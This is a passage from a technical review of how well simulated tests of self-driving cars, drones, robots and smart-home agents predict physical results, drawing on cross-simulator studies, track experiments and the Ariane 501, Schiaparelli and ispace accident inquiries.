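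The search found 229 violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC, and a standard measure of search quality showed no significant difference between the two. The team then ran each set of scenarios in the other simulator. Only 78 of the 229 PreScan violations (34%) also occurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 212 of the 236 Pro-SiVIC violations (90%) also occurred in PreScan.

Across all scenarios, with or without a violation, the two simulators gave the same verdict on 211 of the 400 (53%) that the search chose in PreScan and 376 of the 400 (94%) that it chose in Pro-SiVIC. The agreement rate for the same simulators and system depended on which simulator the search used. A rate measured on random scenarios may therefore not apply to those that a boundary search selects.

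Engineers would also have reached different diagnoses depending on the simulator. In PreScan, the best single predictor of a violation was a car speed above about 19 m/s. In Pro-SiVIC, it was a combination of the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only conclusion that held in both was that the software missed the pedestrian whenever the car travelled at 20 m/s or more.

As with the underwater vehicle, the choice of score partly determines how much a result depends on the simulator. When Borg and colleagues reran the Pro-SiVIC scenarios in PreScan, the closest distance between the pedestrian and the car's warning zone changed by no more than a metre in 87% of them. The shortest time to collision, which depends on what the simulated sensor detects, changed by more than 3.5 seconds in almost half. They recommended testing in more than one simulator and using scores that rely less on a simulator's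 internals.

### Keeping only the failures that simulators share

Later work turned the second recommendation into methods that report a failure only if several simulators reproduce it. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) called their method *digital siblings* in *Two is Better Than One*. They tested three lane-keeping neural networks in two general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and Udacity. They searched for difficult roads separately in each simulator, then tested the roads from each search in the other simulator. They grouped the roads by number of turns and sharpest curve, and estimated each group's failure probability in each simulator. The combined estimate is the product of the two probabilities, so it is high only if both are high.

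To see whether combining the simulators helped, they compared the combined estimate with results from a third simulator, a virtual replica of a real car at one-sixteenth scale. Each network came in two versions, one trained on simulated camera images and one on images altered to look real, which made six cases. In four of them, the combined estimate matched the replica's failure probabilities better than either simulator did alone, but the gains were modest. In the best match of the four, the correlation with the replica was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for the better single simulator. With the realistic-looking images, the combined estimate's correlations were only 0.42 to 0.46.

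The product rule removes false alarms but produces more false passes. On roads with three turns and a moderately sharp curve, one network failed in Udacity but passed in BeamNG and in the replica, so discarding the failure was correct. The rule would also have discarded the failure if the network had failed in the replica. Biagiola and colleagues describe the rule as conservative, meaning that it reports failures sparingly. A safety engineer would usually call a rule conservative if it did the opposite and kept any failure from either simulator until a physical test ruled it out.

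The digital siblings method combines results only after both searches have finished, so each search can waste time on failures caused by quirks of its own simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) addresses this with MultiSim, which runs every new road in two simulators during the search. It looks for roads on which the car strays far from the lane centre in both, by similar amounts. The experiments used BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, and each search's results were checked in the simulators it had not used. A failure counted as valid if it recurred in all five repeat runs in each of those simulators.

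On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid. The paper's introduction gives 65% for digital siblings and 47% for single-simulator search, but a later summary reverses those two figures. The test was also stricter for single-simulator search, whose failures had to recur in two further simulators, while MultiSim's had to recur in only one. If each extra simulator independently reproduced 70% of failures, 49% would recur in both, so the stricter test alone could explain a gap of this size.

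The number of valid failures found in a fixed time is a fairer measure, because a failure counts as valid only if it occurs in all three simulators. On this measure, the result depended on the network. For DAVE-2, searching in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best MultiSim pair. For TCP, two of the three MultiSim pairs found clearly more than the single-simulator searches.

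Agreement also varied sharply with the system under test. When MultiSim searched in BeamNG and Donkey, Udacity reproduced 99% of the failures for DAVE-2 and 98% for a second network, but only 26% for TCP. So a pair of simulators that gives trustworthy results for one version of the software may not do so for the next.

The two high figures may also be less impressive than they look. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that Udacity's car steered less well than the other two, and suggested this as a reason Udacity produced many failures of its own but seemed reliable as a check. A simulator in which the car leaves the road easily will reproduce most failures found in other simulators, whether or not they are real.

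Finally, the team trained a classifier to predict where the simulators would disagree and had MultiSim skip those roads. The predicted disagreements lay between the passing and failing regions. This is expected from the discrepancy equation, since a moderate difference between simulators changes a verdict only where the safety margin is small. Skipping these roads helps collect clear-cut failures but steers the search away from the performance boundary. For boundary testing, it makes more sense to send predicted disagreements to the more detailed simulator, as SimFusion does.

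### Simulators whose results change from run to run

All these comparisons assume that a scenario gets the same verdict each time a simulator runs it, but the verdict often changes. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) repeated random tests in five set-ups based on CARLA and BeamNG. The share of tests whose verdict changed between runs ranged from 1% to 74%, depending on the set-up and the requirement. In one CARLA scenario, the car drove normally in the first run, but in a later run it left the road, entered a parking lot and hit a building. Running each test several times and keeping the worst result revealed between 12 and 888 more failures than running each test once.

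Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), a research group at the University of Sheffield, followed this up in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*. They found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially unstable in CARLA and none were in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator. Their extended study, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran each scenario ten times. In CARLA, 96 of 220 scenarios (43.6%) had more than one outcome, compared with 3 of 1,000 in MetaDrive. The study counted any change in the number of rule violations as a different outcome, so some of these scenarios may have failed every time, with one collision in some runs and two in others.

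The instability usually began when the simulator set up the scenario. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, two runs differed within the first three sets of sensor readings. Such differences can grow. In one motorway scenario, the car in the next lane was sometimes ahead of the test vehicle when it cut in and sometimes behind, so the collision was severe in one run and mild in another. Collisions with other vehicles, which are among the results testers care about most, were also some of the most variable.

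Osikowicz and colleagues distinguish this accidental variation from deliberate randomness, such as the navigation drift in the underwater simulator. Deliberate randomness represents something that varies in the real world, and testers can replay a run by fixing the random seed. Accidental variation doesn't represent anything on the road, and may come from parallel computation, rounding errors or the underlying game engine.

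Repeatable simulator results don't necessarily represent real driving. A tester can run a scenario many times to estimate how often it fails in the simulator, but the estimate still contains the simulator's systematic error. MetaDrive's verdicts hardly ever changed, yet its scenarios in this study had no pedestrians or cyclists, so they could not reveal a failure to stop for one. A real car also doesn't behave identically on every run, so a perfectly repeatable simulator may show a sharp boundary between passing and failing where there is really a range of conditions in which the car sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

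Instability does interfere with comparisons between simulators, though. If a scenario fails in half of its runs, two single runs in the same simulator will give different verdicts half of the time. An experimenter who made one of those runs in another simulator might attribute the disagreement to the change of simulator. Comparing repeated runs in one simulator first gives a baseline for how much disagreement to expect.

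The comparisons above took different precautions against inconsistent results. Borg's team ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result, because their set-up was losing about a fifth of the simulator's messages. MultiSim's five repeat runs serve the same purpose. For SimFusion, the team reran scenarios with inconsistent outcomes in the detailed simulators, and their preliminary tests showed no substantial instability. Stability matters here because CARLA was the reference for two of SimFusion's three situations. The Sheffield figure comes from different driving software and scenarios, so it doesn't transfer directly, but it is a reason to repeat any CARLA test before relying on its result.

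### From agreement to truth

Suppose that every scenario has one definite verdict in reality, and call a simulator's verdict wrong if it differs from that. Since there are only two possible verdicts, two simulators disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. If e₁ and e₂ are the shares of scenarios that each simulator gets wrong, D is the share on which they disagree, and B is the share that both get wrong, then

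e₁ + e₂ = D + 2B

Disagreement between simulators therefore sets a minimum on their error. FrenetiX's two simulators disagreed on 37.7% of scenarios, so at least one simulator must have been wrong on at least about 19% of them. For Autoware Mini's pair, the minimum is 11%. Calculating these minimums requires no physical tests, and they are the most solid results this kind of experiment can provide.

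Agreement sets no maximum, because comparing the two simulators cannot measure B. If two simulators each give the wrong verdict in 10% of scenarios and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of scenarios, and almost 99% of the shared verdicts are correct. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every scenario, but only 90% of the shared verdicts are correct.

Testing in several simulators therefore helps only to the extent that their errors are independent, and there are reasons to expect overlap. According to Sorokin and colleagues, Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body. Experimenters also deliberately make the simulators more alike. For a fair comparison, the digital siblings and MultiSim teams gave all their simulators the same kind of asphalt road on a flat green surface, and the MultiSim tests all used sunny weather.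 Borg's team removed buildings and shadows. These controls are sensible, but they mean that every simulator in the comparison misses the same kinds of failure. For example, if a car's camera fails only in heavy rain, tests in three sunny simulators will all miss the problem.

Knowing which components two simulators share isn't enough to tell how far their errors overlap, either. The replica used as the reference for digital siblings is the Donkey simulator, which shares an engine with Udacity. But BeamNG, which has a different engine and models the car as a deformable body, matched the replica's failure probabilities better than Udacity did in five of the six cases.

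Each of these experiments uses another simulator as its reference. Biagiola and colleagues drove the physical model car to collect camera images, but they took their reference verdicts from its replica. SimFusion's "confirmed" failures are failures in CARLA or BeamNG.tech. The experiments do not test whether a simulator that generates lidar data is closer to reality than one that gives the software the exact position of every obstacle, although this is a reasonable expectation. The smart-home simulators in *SimVerity* show how such an expectation can fail, since they agreed with each other and were both wrong about the lamps.

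Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that pair simulated and physical runs of the same driving software and judge both by the same pass criteria. They want the benchmarks to report all four combinations of simulated and physical pass/fail verdicts, and to separate routine scenarios from those near a boundary, so that many easy passes don't hide important disagreements between simulation and physical runs.

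## Experiments that repeat simulated tests on physical systems

The benchmark that Lambertenghi and colleagues call for needs a physical run to match every simulated one, and physical runs take time and equipment. A few research groups have done such runs, using vehicles that range from a full-size car to a toy-sized one and, in one case, household lamps. Their results give direct counts of false passes and false alarms, though the counts are small.

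### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a self-driving car at GoMentum Station, a closed test site in California. They first built a digital copy of part of the site from lidar and camera recordings, detailed enough to include cracks in the road. The open-source driving software Apollo controlled both the simulated car and the real one.

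In every test, the car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian stepped into the road, stopped and then walked on. Three parameters varied: how long the pedestrian waited before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walked before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and how long they stood still (1 to 3 seconds). A run was unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so at this threshold the centre of a pedestrian directly in front of the car would be only 0.4 metres from the bumper.

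The team simulated 1,294 scenarios, of which about 2% were unsafe, and picked seven to repeat on the track. Two had failed in simulation, three had passed but were close to failures in the test space, and two had passed and were surrounded only by other passes. A motor and pulley pulled a dummy pedestrian across the road. Eight people spent half a day setting up and did about 25 runs in the other half.

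The table gives the closest distance between car and pedestrian in metres, with unsafe runs in bold.

| Scenario | In simulation | On the track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated failure 1 | **2.23** | **2.06**, **2.24**, 4.02, 6.19 |
| Simulated failure 2 | **1.91** | **2.44**, 3.24, **1.58**, **2.24** |
| Pass near failures 1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 |
| Pass near failures 2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 |
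| Pass near failures 3 | 5.85 | **1.94**, 6.36, 5.73 |
| Pass far from failures 1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 |
| Pass far from failures 2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 |

Of the eight physical runs of scenarios that had failed in simulation, five were unsafe (62.5%), and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of scenarios that had passed in simulation, 14 were safe (93.3%). Even if those 15 runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from 0.2% to 32%. The failure rate is higher when counted by scenario, since one of the five scenarios that had passed in simulation failed at least once on the track.

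In the false pass, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, where the simulation had predicted 5.85 metres. The simulated safety margin was 3.35 metres, the second largest of the seven and larger than that of one scenario the team had selected as robustly safe. Ranking the scenarios by simulated margin would have put this one near the bottom of the list for physical testing. The team included it because there were failures near it in the test space.

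The average discrepancy would also have been misleading. It was about +1.5 metres, which makes the simulator look cautious, because the real car stayed farther from the pedestrian than the simulated one in 17 of the 23 track runs. But the individual discrepancies ranged from −3.9 to +9.6 metres, so in at least one run the real car came 3.9 metres closer to the pedestrian than the simulated one.

Part of this spread came from the track equipment, which could not start the dummy automatically. An operator started it by hand when a countdown ended, so the scenario on the track never exactly matched the simulated one. To remove this effect, Fremont and colleagues extracted the actual timings from several track runs and simulated each run five more times. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation between two paths in space or time and treats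 one metre as equal to one second. The average distance between the real path and the new simulations was between 5 and 11, compared with 1 to 4 among the repeated simulations.

In conformance theory, a tolerance ε that large would leave all seven scenarios undecided, because the largest simulated margin was 3.45 metres. The team concluded that their simulator was useful for finding track tests but not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

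They also replayed the track data to find the causes of the six unsafe runs. In four, the planning software kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going ahead. In one, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The collision, in the sixth run, followed a failure to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. This diagnosis covers only the track runs, so a failure that "transferred" may have had a different cause in simulation, which matters to an engineer who plans to use the simulated failure for debugging.

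### A model car and its digital copy

The Californian team could run only seven scenarios with a full-size car. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran several hundred by using a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre indoor track. They copied the track into a simulator and matched the simulated camera's position, frame rate and field of view to those of the real one. Most importantly, they ran every scenario both in simulation and on the real track, regardless of its result in simulation.

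In one study, researchers tested three lane-keeping neural networks that had each driven 50 laps without leaving the road. To provoke failures, they corrupted the camera images with 19 effects, such as blur, noise and artificial fog, at five strengths. Each network drove one lap in simulation and one on a physical track for every effect and strength, which made 285 pairs of runs. In 165 pairs (58%), the failure was equally severe in both runs or absent from both. It was worse on the physical track in 76 pairs (27%) and worse in simulation in 44 (15%).

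Combining two of their tables gives approximate pass and fail counts:

| | Passed on the physical track | Failed on the physical track |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed in simulation** | 61 | 25 |
| **Failed in simulation** | about 18 | about 181 |

The simulated and physical verdicts agree in roughly 85% of pairs. However, the physical car failed in 25 of the 86 tests that passed in simulation (29%), and in 21 of those 25 it left the track and could not get back. Only about 9% of the simulated failures were false alarms. The counts are approximate because one table has 86 simulated passes and the other has 88.

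The simulator may not account for all of the disagreement between simulated and physical results. Stocco and colleagues trained each network twice, once on simulated images and once on real ones, so the software under test differed slightly between the two settings. They also ran each test only once in each setting, and some verdicts might have changed on a second run.

A second set of tests gave the opposite result. The team added a faint pattern to the camera images, either throughout the lap or only near a curve. The pattern was computed from the network's own training images to push the steering to one side. The failure was worse in simulation in 16 of these 36 pairs and worse on the physical track in none. One network failed under eight of its 12 attacks in simulation and none in reality. According to the team, real images contain enough natural variation to weaken the pattern, while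 clean simulated images do not. The simulator therefore understated failures from blurred images and overstated failures from deliberate attacks, so no single correction could have fixed both.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* extends this kind of comparison to the stages between simulation and reality. It describes tests of two types of driving software on a small indoor vehicle in four set-ups: pure simulation, a real vehicle in virtual surroundings, a mixture of real and virtual surroundings, and a fully physical test. A failure that appears in one set-up but not the next gives a clue to which component is responsible. A direct comparison of two complete settings, as in *Mind the Gap!*, can't provide that clue.

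### A drone, a walking robot and a stunt car

Some projects use physical data to make the simulation more realistic before searching for failures. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) presents Surrealist, a tool that does this for drones. It takes the log of a real flight and adjusts the obstacles in a simulator until the simulated drone follows the same path.

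The real flight went around a cargo container in an empty car park. Surrealist ran ten searches from each of two initial guesses about the obstacle. The average gap between the simulated and real paths, measured by the Fréchet distance (which reflects the largest separation between two paths), fell from 6.87 to 1.14 metres for one guess and from 2.25 to 1.05 metres for the other. The remaining gap was about the same size as the difference between repeated simulations of one scenario.

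This is an impressive fit to one flight, but the ten searches ended with different obstacles that all produced nearly the same path, so a good match doesn't show that the simulated scene is right. The braking model without a delay had the same weakness, since with the wrong friction it reproduced one stop exactly but got the boundary wrong. A second flight on another route would have been a better test of the fitted scene.

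Surrealist also searches for harder scenarios. MazraehKhatiri started from a separate simulated mission in which the drone flew safely around one tall obstacle, and the tool varied a second obstacle. In the scenarios it found, the drone crashed in 25% of runs and came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 84%. These runs may well have exposed a real defect in the navigation software, as the dissertation concludes, but they were all simulated, and no one repeated them in physical flights to check whether the crashes were false alarms.

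Physical field tests of the navigation software released by ANYbotics, which makes four-legged inspection robots, revealed two new types of failure. Engineers then used Surrealist to build simulated tests intended to reproduce them. This is a sound way to investigate known failures, but it relies on field tests to discover them.

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes tests of the J-turn, in which a reversing car swings around to face the other way. Because a failed attempt can roll the car over, the team used simulation to find the lowest-risk conditions and ran the real car in those. They then compared a handful of measurements from the real runs with 98 simulated runs. The comparison revealed a defect in the simulator that neither set of data showed alone. The simulated car rotated as the real one did, but its errors in sideways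 acceleration and body roll were inconsistent with each other, because in a real vehicle a larger sideways acceleration produces a larger roll.

### Lamps in a smart home

The most systematic measurements of false passes come from a setting where failures do no damage. Zhan and colleagues, whose smart-home experiments came up earlier, wanted to know how far a simulated pass justifies letting an AI agent control real devices. They call a simulated pass that fails in reality a "false clearance", and define its risk as a conditional probability:

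False Clearance Risk = P(fails on the real system | passes in simulation)

The false clearance risk is the share of simulated passes that fail on the physical system. The overall agreement rate also counts tests that fail in both settings, so it can stay high even when many simulated passes are false. For the model car, agreement was about 85% and the false clearance risk was 29%.

The team also allowed a third verdict, "abstain", for cases with inadequate evidence. Before each session, they checked whether the camera could distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one. If it couldn't, they excluded the affected trials from the rate but reported their number, so that missing evidence would not be counted as agreement.

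The simulator passed all 240 light trials, and the number of false passes among them depends on what counts as success:

| What counts as success | Simulated passes that failed physically |
|---|---|
| The change is already in place when the command returns as complete | 240 of 240 |
| The home's software reports the new state at the time of the check | 20 of 240 |
| The camera sees the new state at the time of the check | 42 of 240 |
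| The lamp eventually settles in the right state | 0 of 240 |

All 42 failures that the camera detected (17.5%) occurred in checks made within a quarter of a second of a command to switch a lamp off. The percentage therefore depends on how many early checks the experimenters scheduled, and it would have been zero with later checks only.

These 240 trials replayed fixed commands. In a separate test, an AI agent chose the actions itself, and 12 of the 32 runs that passed in simulation failed the camera check. Again, every lamp ended up in the right state.

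The second simulator never disagreed with the first and also passed 21 trials that the camera recorded as failures. Requiring a pass from both simulators lowered the measured risk only from 18.75% to 17.5%, and it did so by discarding a quarter of the cases. The second simulator advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it could not evaluate the fastest checks.

Physical measurements helped predict further failures. The team built a risk profile from measured trials and applied it unchanged to a new arrangement in which a door sensor switched a lamp. Its forecasts were better than those of a simpler profile in all 11 sessions, which comprised 132 trials. In the second round, when the room's light was controlled, a plain table of each device's past timings predicted failures better than the risk profile in seven of eight sessions. The simulator's results were the worst predictor in both rounds.

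It would be a mistake to apply any of these percentages to vehicles. They do not even hold for all lamps. At two other sites, Zhan and colleagues ran 200 trials and found no false clearances in completion, reported state or final state, because the devices there report a change only after confirming it. (The cameras at those sites could not time sub-second changes, so the team abstained on those.)

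A late response matters more in a car than in a lamp because the car keeps moving during the delay. In the earlier braking example, the car travelled 4 metres further during an extra delay of 0.2 seconds, enough to turn a pass into a collision. The car's new position then changes what its sensors detect next, so errors can build up in a way they can't with a lamp. Engineers can use the same measure for vehicles, but they have to collect new data.

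### What researchers usually measure

Even studies of the gap between simulation and reality rarely count false passes. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, 132 make a direct or matched comparison with reality. The four main categories of measurement are sensor data or perception (107 studies), driving behaviour (96), vehicle dynamics (37) and safety outcomes such as collisions (34). Only eight studies, including *Mind the Gap!*, report pass/fail or disengagement rates.

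Of the studies, 61 report metrics from two or more of these families, nine from at least three, and three from all four. This makes it hard to follow an error from its source to its consequence. A difference in the camera image matters to a tester only if it changes how the car drives enough to alter the verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better images may leave behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can reverse a verdict close to a braking threshold. They could not determine how many of the 235 studies trace errors all the way from source to verdict, and a study that reports several metrics does not necessarily do so.

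In normal driving, the model car's steering angles in simulation and reality were statistically indistinguishable for all three networks, but its position in the lane differed, and the physical car followed a more jagged path. Stocco and colleagues would have missed this gap if they had measured only steering angles. The physical car had no instrument for measuring its lane position, so the team trained another neural network to estimate it from camera images. The average error was 2.3 centimetres on a track 52 centimetres wide.

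Research is also uneven across the components of a simulator. Only seven of the 235 mapped studies deal with the vehicle's estimate of its own position, although drift in that estimate blurred the underwater vehicle's boundaries. Of the 235 studies, 188 have no public code, data or other material, so outsiders usually can't count the verdicts for themselves. The mapping covers peer-reviewed work in English since 2018. Companies may have better unpublished evidence.

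### Which simulated tests to repeat

Finding false passes, where a system passes in simulation but fails physically, requires physical tests of scenarios that passed in simulation. A boundary search produces a list of simulated failures and their close neighbours, and a team with little track time may repeat only the failures. This shows which failures are real and which are false alarms, but even if every failure recurs, the team learns nothing about failures that the simulator does not reproduce.

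False passes are hard to find because so many scenarios pass in simulation. In the track study, about 26 of the 1,294 simulated scenarios failed and nearly 1,270 passed. If 2% of those passes were false, about 25 scenarios that passed in simulation would fail on the track, roughly as many as the failures the simulation found. A tester choosing passes at random would need 149 track runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 25 runs a day, this would take eight people six days.

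Even this holds only if a hidden failure appears in every run. The false pass on the track was unsafe in only one of three runs, so a tester who ran it once would probably have recorded a correct pass. If all the hidden failures appeared that rarely, the number of runs needed would rise to about 450.

Testers can improve their odds of finding a simulated pass that fails on the physical system by choosing which passes to repeat. Fremont and colleagues favoured passes close to simulated failures. One of the ten physical runs of these passes was unsafe, compared with none of the five runs of passes farther away. That is too little data to tell whether the choice helped. Tests near a simulated boundary also can't reveal a failure region that is missing from the simulation altogether.

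The model-car team tried a different approach, based on the network's own uncertainty. They processed each camera image repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, and took the spread in the resulting steering angles as a measure of how unsure the network was. They then divided the 86 simulated passes into those with high and low uncertainty:

| Uncertainty in simulation | Simulated passes | Failed on the physical track |
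|---|---|---|
| High | 42 | 21 (50%) |
| Low | 44 | 4 (9%) |

Repeating only the high-uncertainty passes would have halved the physical testing and found 21 of the 25 false passes. For anyone with a limited testing budget, this is the most encouraging result in these experiments, because the signal comes from simulated runs that look like successes. But the four false passes it missed all hid severe failures. The paper reports this loss as about 5% of all simulated passes, but the more relevant figure is 19%, the share of the 21 severe failures that were missed. The method also works only if the simulation includes conditions that make the network uncertain. If the simulated sun never shines into the camera, for example, the network's uncertainty will not rise.

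Physical tests selected to find false passes give a poor estimate of how common false passes are. Half of the high-uncertainty passes failed in physical tests, but only 29% of all the simulated passes did. To estimate the false clearance risk for a whole test space, a tester has to draw some of the physical tests at random from all the simulated passes. The model-car team could run every test physically instead of selecting some, since their car and track cost about $500.

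Full-size vehicles limit which simulated tests a team can repeat, whatever rule it uses to select them. In the track study, the simulation also produced unsafe runs in which the pedestrian set off late, but these were difficult to stage with the track equipment, so the team took its failures from another part of the test space. The stunt-driving team chose to do its real runs where the simulation predicted the least danger. Such runs check only the safest simulated passes, leaving no physical check on the scenarios in which a false pass would do the most harm.

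## What accident investigations and engineers report

Researchers who compare simulation with reality mostly work with small vehicles and staged events. Accident investigators study full-scale systems whose developers had strong incentives to make their simulations accurate. Investigators can also read out memory chips and rerun the original software to establish a cause in detail.

Accident inquiries cannot show how often a poor model leads to an accident, because missions that succeed despite one are rarely examined as closely. There is no sign that any of the three space projects below used boundary search, so whether a search would have caught each fault is a judgement based on what the simulators contained.

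### Ariane 501: the missing flight software

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course on its first flight, about 37 seconds after its main engine's ignition sequence began, then broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the independent inquiry, traced the accident to the inertial reference system, a sensor unit with its own computer that measures the rocket's orientation and motion. The rocket carried two identical units, one active and one on standby.

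The software in Ariane 5's inertial reference systems came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine aligned the sensors before lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, when it no longer served a purpose. It converted a value related to horizontal speed to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold numbers above 32,767. Engineers had protected four of the seven variables at risk of overflow, but left this one unprotected because they believed it was either physically limited or had a large margin.

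Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value exceeded the limit. The standby unit shut down, and the active unit did the same a twentieth of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart. The alignment routine would have ended by itself ten seconds later.

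Before the flight, the developers ran many closed-loop simulations, in which the main computer's commands change the simulated flight and the results feed back into the computer. The simulations covered the planned trajectory, disturbed trajectories and equipment failures. Much of the equipment was real, but software modules replaced the two inertial units.

The project originally planned to include the real units and feed them artificial sensor signals, but dropped the idea in 1992. The test electronics could not generate signals precise enough to check the navigation, and a real unit cannot simulate its own breakdown. The engineers also considered the units fully qualified by separate tests, but those tests had never used the Ariane 5 trajectory because the project partners had agreed to leave it out of the unit's specification. Lions accepted the technical arguments but thought it clearly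 better to give up some accuracy and test the whole system, including the software that later failed.

A boundary search over this simulator could not have found the fault, whatever trajectories it tried, because the substitute modules did not run the code that overflowed. A search that could also switch equipment off might have shown that the rocket is lost when both inertial units stop at once, but not that a normal flight would stop them.

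A single simulation of the planned flight using the inertial reference unit's own software would have exposed the fault behind the Ariane 501 failure. After the accident, engineers ran that software on a computer with the recorded trajectory and reproduced the failure. Lions concluded that a ground test of the unit with simulated Ariane 5 accelerations would also have exposed the fault. He said only that including the unit in whole-flight simulations "could" have revealed it. The corrective measures in ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* include simulating real trajectories on the unit's electronics.

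### Schiaparelli: a parachute model that was too mild

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent the Schiaparelli lander to Mars to demonstrate landing technology for a later mission. On 19 October 2016, the lander hit the ground at about 150 metres per second. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), an abridged version of the inquiry board's report, describes how a brief sensor overload caused the crash.

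The lander opened its parachute at about twice the speed of sound, three minutes after entering the atmosphere. As the parachute inflated, the lander swung faster than its gyroscopes could measure, and the sensor unit raised a "saturation" flag. The lander was swinging back and forth about 2.5 times a second, but while the flag was set, the navigation software calculated its orientation as if it were turning steadily at the highest measurable rate. The resulting estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees, or nearly upside down.

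The error became critical about a minute later, when the radar altimeter came on. The software calculates height by multiplying the radar distance by the cosine of the lander's estimated tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a true height of 3.7 kilometres would come out as −3.6 kilometres. An onboard check detected a mismatch between the radar and the other sensors, but after five seconds the software used the radar readings because landing was impossible without them. It released the parachute, fired the thrusters for three seconds and switched them off about 3.7 kilometres above the ground.

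The project had relied on one end-to-end simulator to verify the landing, running it many times under randomly varied conditions. Tolker-Nielsen comments that "one mistake in any of the sub-models can ruin everything". The parachute model omitted *area oscillations*, in which the canopy's open area repeatedly grows and shrinks, varying its pull on the lander. The inquiry board found that this effect alone could explain the violent swinging.

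Other specialists already knew about the effect. NASA had wind-tunnel and flight experience with such parachutes, and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory had a more detailed model. When the laboratory simulated Schiaparelli's parachute deployment for the inquiry, a substantial number of runs exceeded the gyroscopes' limit. In this case, a second simulator could have exposed the error because its builders had included physics that the first one lacked. The project had cancelled a high-altitude drop test, but it would not have helped because the drop was subsonic and the oscillations become severe only at supersonic speeds.

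The engineers also wrongly believed that the saturation flag lasted 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees per second, for example, that would add an error of about 2 degrees, while an error of 165 degrees takes about a second to build up. Nobody had recorded the flag's real duration when the project accepted the unit, or tested the unit's saturation behaviour after delivery. The main contractor had written the simulated version of the unit, but the board thought the supplier should have written it.

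A boundary search might have given a warning, depending on what it scored. Random runs before the flight had shown that rates above 150 degrees per second were possible, and the board criticised the project for not exploring the worst conditions around that case. A search that scored how close each run came to the gyroscopes' limit would have concentrated on similar cases, and might have crossed the limit even with the mild parachute model. However, the project did not regard saturation as a danger, so its engineers had no reason to choose that score. If they had scored only the landing, and the simulated saturation flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, as they believed it would, the search would probably have found nothing, because the resulting error of 2 degrees would not have caused a crash.

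The board judged that the real landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, and that the other root causes would then probably never have been found. Engineers might have taken the successful landing as confirmation of an incorrect parachute model.

### The ispace lander: a cliff on the new route

The third account comes from the lander's operator, the Japanese company ispace, and no independent inquiry has confirmed it. ispace attempted its first Moon landing on 26 April 2023 and published its explanation a month later in *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023).

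On its way to the landing site, the lander passed over a cliff about 3 kilometres high at the rim of a crater, and the measured altitude rose sharply. The reading was correct, but it differed from the software's estimate by more than a preset amount, so the software treated the sensor as faulty and ignored it from then on. At the planned landing time, the software estimated the altitude as zero while the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. The lander continued to descend at less than 1 metre per second until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

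According to SpaceNews, ispace's chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, said the company had programmed the software to reject such readings to protect against sensor failure.

The company completed its critical design review, the formal check of the finished design, in February 2021 and later changed the landing site. It ran numerous landing simulations but concluded that they had not adequately incorporated the lunar surroundings along the route.

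A search could probably have found this failure if the simulator accepted different terrain. If the height of the cliff were a parameter, the software would accept the altitude reading over a low cliff and reject it over a high one. RAPT looks for sharp performance boundaries like this. The flight software already contained the rule that failed, so the only fault may have been in the test space. But if the simulator's terrain was too coarse or smooth to reproduce the cliff, a search would also have missed it. As with Ariane, one realistic run of the planned route might have been enough to reveal the failure.

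### Failures close to the plan

None of these failures required unusual conditions. Ariane 5 was flying normally when its inertial units stopped. The inquiry board found that Schiaparelli's parachute opened at Mach 2.05, within the predicted range of 1.88 to 2.07. The ispace lander was following its planned route.

Selecting physical tests near simulated boundaries could have missed the Ariane fault, which occurred on the planned trajectory. A search over the simulator would probably have highlighted heavily disturbed trajectories instead. A project that reserved some physical tests for ordinary scenarios, using as much real equipment as possible, would have had a better chance of finding the fault. Lions recommended a test facility with this kind of equipment and complete simulations before every mission.

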